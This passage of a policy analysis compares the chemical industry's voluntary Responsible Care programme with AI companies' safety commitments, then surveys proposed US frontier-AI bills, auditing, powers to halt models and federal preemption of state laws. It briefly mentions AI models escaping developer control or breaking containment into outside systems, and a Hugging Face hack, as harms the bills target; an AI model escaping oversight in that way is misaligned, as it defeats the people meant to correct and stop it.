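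### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers have had much longer to study Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary safety programme. It began in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association required every member to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accidents. Members assessed themselves for more than a decade, and the association is not known to have expelled any of them for ignoring the codes.

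King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) by comparing members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used data on about 3,600 factories owned by some 1,500 companies, from a public register of the toxic emissions that American factories are legally required to report. They gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. The members' factories improved more slowly than the others.

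Companies with dirtier or more difficult factories may have been keener to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to control for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members were several years behind similar non-members.

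The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The difference is most likely due to self-interest, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. So the programme seems to have worked, even without sanctions, where members had their own reasons to act.

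From 2005, the association required independent auditors to certify members' management systems, and a company that refused could lose its membership. The effect of this change is hard to isolate because companies that disliked the audits could leave. The membership therefore differed before and after 2005, and a cleaner average might only mean that the worst companies had left.

*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared the programmes of four trade associations. Heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care, which then had no real sanctions. The forest industry's association did expel members that broke its rules, and its programme tended to attract cleaner companies. The threat of expulsion seems to affect which companies join as well as how they behave afterwards.

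Some of this applies to AI. Developers have strong reasons of their own to stop an agent from hacking a customer, just as chemical companies had reasons to prevent explosions. They have weaker reasons to spend money on dangers that would mostly affect other people or may never materialise. The chemical industry's record suggests that developers are more likely to break promises about these dangers.

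The statistics apply much less well to AI companies. Responsible Care had well over a hundred member companies, and many more non-members to compare them with. Nearly every leading American AI developer has signed some voluntary commitment, so there is almost no comparison group. Having so few companies also has an advantage, because a journalist can follow six closely and notice when one falls behind. Nuclear operators are in roughly the same position.

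The biggest difference is the data available. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care members were lagging because federal law made every large factory report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. No such register exists for the safety of AI models. If chemical companies had chosen which emissions to publish, the program might well have looked like a success.

### Terms, dates, checks and penalties

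The cases suggest that some features of a commitment matter more than others, but there are too few to show exactly how much any one contributes. A company is also more likely to accept precise terms for something it already plans to do.

Voluntary commitments need specific terms, but specific terms do not ensure that companies keep them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Because OpenAI had named a figure, outsiders could see that it had not kept its promise.

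xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened, and promised an updated version within three months. The Midas Project noticed in May that xAI had missed the deadline, and the next substantial version came in August. xAI suffered no penalty beyond some bad press.

Companies seem more likely to keep a commitment when someone with power over them expects it. To get California's approval for its corporate restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with the state's attorney general. The agreement required the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company, dismisses this as the bare minimum. The commitment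 was certainly easy to keep, much easier than one to pause a model, but OpenAI kept it in full.

Outside checks help most when the company being checked does not control the checker. The best evidence is a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

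The Gujarat factories had to meet legal limits, and a regulator could close them, so their managers had good reason to fear an honest report. Companies that signed the accord choose their own auditors and face no set penalty.

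## Bills in Congress that would make oversight mandatory

The auditors in Gujarat had a regulator behind them that could close a factory. Congress could give AI auditors similar backing, but neither house appears to have passed a bill on the safety of frontier models by early December 2026. These are the main proposals:

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members of each party. They introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as before the House committees on energy and commerce and on science.
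- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day. Developers would have to keep a working way to shut their systems down.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in autumn 2025. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
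- A Senate bill that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating since the summer, but apparently have not introduced.
- A draft that Anthropic wrote and showed to congressional offices. It has no known sponsor.

Other members have announced plans that are much narrower or much broader. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a plan for NIST guidelines on tracking AI agents and a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently. Any bill not enacted by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

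### The March recommendations and the June draft

In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that unduly burden companies. States would keep their powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and their own use of AI. The White House advised against creating a new federal regulator and preferred to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. It wanted national security agencies to have the technical skill to understand the risks of frontier models, and to consult developers about them. It did not propose mandatory tests, licences for testers or a power to stop a release.

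On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the June order, Obernolte and Trahan published a far more demanding text, a 269-page discussion draft of their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan, disclose each new model's risks before release, and let licensed auditors check their compliance every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how companies build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

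The draft would also give CAISI a statutory basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In 2024, committees in both houses approved bills to make the centre permanent, but neither bill got a floor vote.

The draft might have gone to as many as eight committees if filed as one bill, so its authors split it up. The House science committee, which oversees NIST, approved eleven of the resulting bills in July, presumably including the CAISI provisions. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a recombined package in December, but neither appears to have happened yet.

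### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places developers in three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it. It must also tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours.
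- A company that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every year, an outside auditor must check whether it did.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over those years must also hire a licensed verifier, who assesses it continuously and reports at least every six months.

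The upper tiers cover only developers that meet thresholds for both revenue and spending, so a rich laboratory that sold nothing could train a frontier model without an audit. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

The verifier's job is harder than the auditor's under the accord, because the verifier must judge whether a company's controls are good enough. The bill defines that as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the same model.

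But the bill fills several of the accord's gaps. The verifier sends each report to the department and the company at the same time, so managers cannot soften it first. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to comment on the plan. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe. However, people could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The company would still choose its verifier, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is a mistake.

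The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in California's SB 53, that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, without advance notice if the danger was too close to allow it. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

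If the act had been in force in June, Lutnick could still have taken Fable 5 offline the same evening, provided he judged the risk catastrophic and imminent. But he would have had to give a reason, tell Anthropic what would get the order lifted, and send Congress a copy within three days. Anthropic could have had a hearing at which the department had to justify the order. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, Anthropic could have gone to court only on constitutional grounds.

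This would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a release, so it might apply to a phone call like the one to OpenAI. However, officials who thought a danger was serious but not catastrophic could still use export controls. A company would then have fewer protections against an order when the danger was smaller.

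Under the act, developers would test their own models and the verifier would check that testing. Developers would not have to give unreleased models to government testers. The secret review under the June order could continue alongside this process.

### The Senate's alternatives

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put the government in charge of testing. The Energy Department would attack models with methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks it expects criminals to use. A developer that released a model without taking part, even as open weights, would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But developers would only have to take part in the tests, not pass them. The bill leaves any permanent system of approvals to a plan that the energy secretary would send to Congress later.

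Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test products. The negotiators were considering a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

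Companies influenced this bill before its text was public. In July the senators were close to an agreement, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to halt models. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that by September both AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the unpublished text.

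### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Politico revealed Anthropic's own bill on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the main terms. Developers would test their models and publish the findings, and outside evaluators would regularly review both the developers and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

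An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other agency could suspend it. The threatened harm would have to exceed the same limits as in the FRONTIER Act and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The draft turns a policy paper that Anthropic published in June into legal language. The table includes the paper's coverage rules and its proposal for fines based on worldwide revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes both.

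| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Hawley and Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations, with more duties for richer companies | In the June paper: above 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Unsettled | Above 10^26 operations |
| Testing | By the company | By the company | Government auditors could test | By the Energy Department |
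| Outside reviewers | Licensed for the largest companies only | Registered, not licensed | Government staff | Independent assessors where feasible |
| Who can stop a release | The commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | A judge, if the department proves such a risk | Probably a court | Nobody, once the company complies with testing |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | In the June paper: a share of worldwide revenue | Unsettled | At least $1 million a day |
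| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Required | Unsettled | No separate duty |
| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides the same rules, and reportedly state orders to suspend a model | Would override some | Leaves them alone |

The reaction from AI safety advocates was mostly hostile. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected the early responses. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was among the kinder critics. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and liked its rules on auditors' access to information, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome review. This is probably the strongest objection, because financial auditors in the Enron era had much the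 same incentive.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode focused on the power to halt a model. By his reading, the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to its view. The draft also requires the judge to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving a dangerous model running. That imbalance is hard to defend if Calvin has read the draft correctly. He concluded that passing the bill would leave people less protected than they are now, because it would take away state courts' power to suspend a model.

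Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) complained that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's list of dangers does appear shorter, since the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

David Sacks, by contrast, said the draft's lower threshold for counting as a frontier system could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). The threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. But if the draft keeps the June paper's financial conditions, very few start-ups would meet them. The Next Web counted about five companies that would.

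Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on 18 October. Mowshowitz reproduced his statement in a second post on thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino compared the court procedure to how officials handle urgent workplace dangers and said a power this large needs a guard against abuse. He conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to rewrite the section on state laws, thought it was probably time to reconsider the harm threshold, and said proposals on evaluators would follow, including ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill since.

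Mowshowitz still argued that officials should take a model down first and debate it afterwards, because some AI disasters may be irreversible. He also said that an incident like the Hugging Face hack would not trigger anything under the draft's thresholds. That seems overstated, because Cimino said the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

Anthropic has unusually good reasons to distrust officials, after the Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted against it in 2026. Bullock acknowledged that even people who take safety seriously might want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making its products hard to switch off. An emergency order that took effect immediately and went before a judge within a few days would address concerns about both safety and abuse. Neither bill provides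 for this. Anthropic's bill would require officials to go to court first, and the FRONTIER Act would keep most challenges out of court for up to 45 days.

### Why preemption is the main bargaining point

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state law. Companies want it because they would prefer one set of rules to fifty, and only Congress can reliably provide it. Safety groups want binding federal standards, and agreeing to preemption is one of the few things they can offer companies in exchange.

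Suppose federal law gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident. New York could still require a report within 24 hours if the federal law sets only a minimum standard, but not if it bars states from setting stricter rules, even if 72 hours proved too slow.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones on three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of this limit. The limit covers fewer subjects than the June draft's freeze on state laws about building models, but it has no expiry date. States would keep their general consumer protection laws, and their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

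States might gain from this exchange, because the act has daily fines and minimum standards for safety frameworks, which SB 53 lacks. But an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would write those standards. An administration that disliked regulation could write weak ones, and California would not be allowed to fill the gap.

Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws without offering something in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on those laws from a budget bill. The June draft offered much more in return, and two technology trade groups supported it. But Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, objected to its preemption clause. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's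 *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

In a September letter, a coalition of safety and consumer groups asked the Senate for mandatory audits and for safety standards set by the government, not the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accepted federal minimum standards but wanted states to remain free to set stricter ones.

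The same month, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and evaluations that a model must go through before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It backed the FRONTIER Act's outside audits but did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

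Anthropic's position is more awkward. It wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the June paper behind its draft, that without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate". Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, questioned whether the October draft met that standard, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said it did not. Cimino's promise to rewrite the section suggests that Anthropic thought the objection had some merit.

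### What the bills would do to co-review

None of these bills would end co-review, but each would change it differently. The White House's March recommendations would leave co-review mostly unchanged, because industry-led standards and informal consultation need no new procedure.

The FRONTIER Act would make most of this process public. The under secretary would have to use notice and comment to set minimum standards for safety frameworks and to decide who can become a licensed verifier. Start-ups and universities could then read and comment on the same proposals as Google. Companies could still meet officials privately before a proposal was published, which is when industry had its greatest advantage in the study of air pollution rules. The act would also exempt verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests, though developers would have to publish redacted copies. It would not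 require anyone to publish the August framework.

Anthropic's draft provides for almost no rulemaking, according to Bullock. That limits what officials can impose on a company they dislike, but it would also leave outsiders few proposed standards to comment on. Evaluators and developers would work out most of the details between themselves.

The Senate proposals deal more with testing than with drafting. Klobuchar wants developers to "work with government experts" to verify and test their models, which would turn CAISI's voluntary partnerships into a legal duty. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would do something similar through the Energy Department. Under either proposal, companies could still help design the tests unless Congress specified who may see them in advance.

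AI companies also play a part in oversight when they help write the law. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Lobbyists have long given members of Congress draft bills, and the public can normally read a bill before it becomes law. Obernolte and Trahan went further by publishing their June draft and inviting anyone to comment.

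### After the midterms

Democrats take control of both houses in January and can expect better terms then, so they have little reason to trade away state laws in December. Trahan was already reworking the FRONTIER Act in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement.

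After the elections, Democrats have 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments, so companies may soon face more state laws. That should make them more eager for a federal law and perhaps willing to accept a tougher one.

Passing such a bill will still be hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted in favour. Some Republicans are interested, including Hawley and Moran, who co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, but there is no sign yet that enough of them would defy the president on this subject to override a veto.

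Democrats can still investigate without the president's signature. A House committee could subpoena the August framework, the earlier draft and the comments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The White House might claim executive privilege over its own papers, but the committee could also ask the three companies for whatever they sent.
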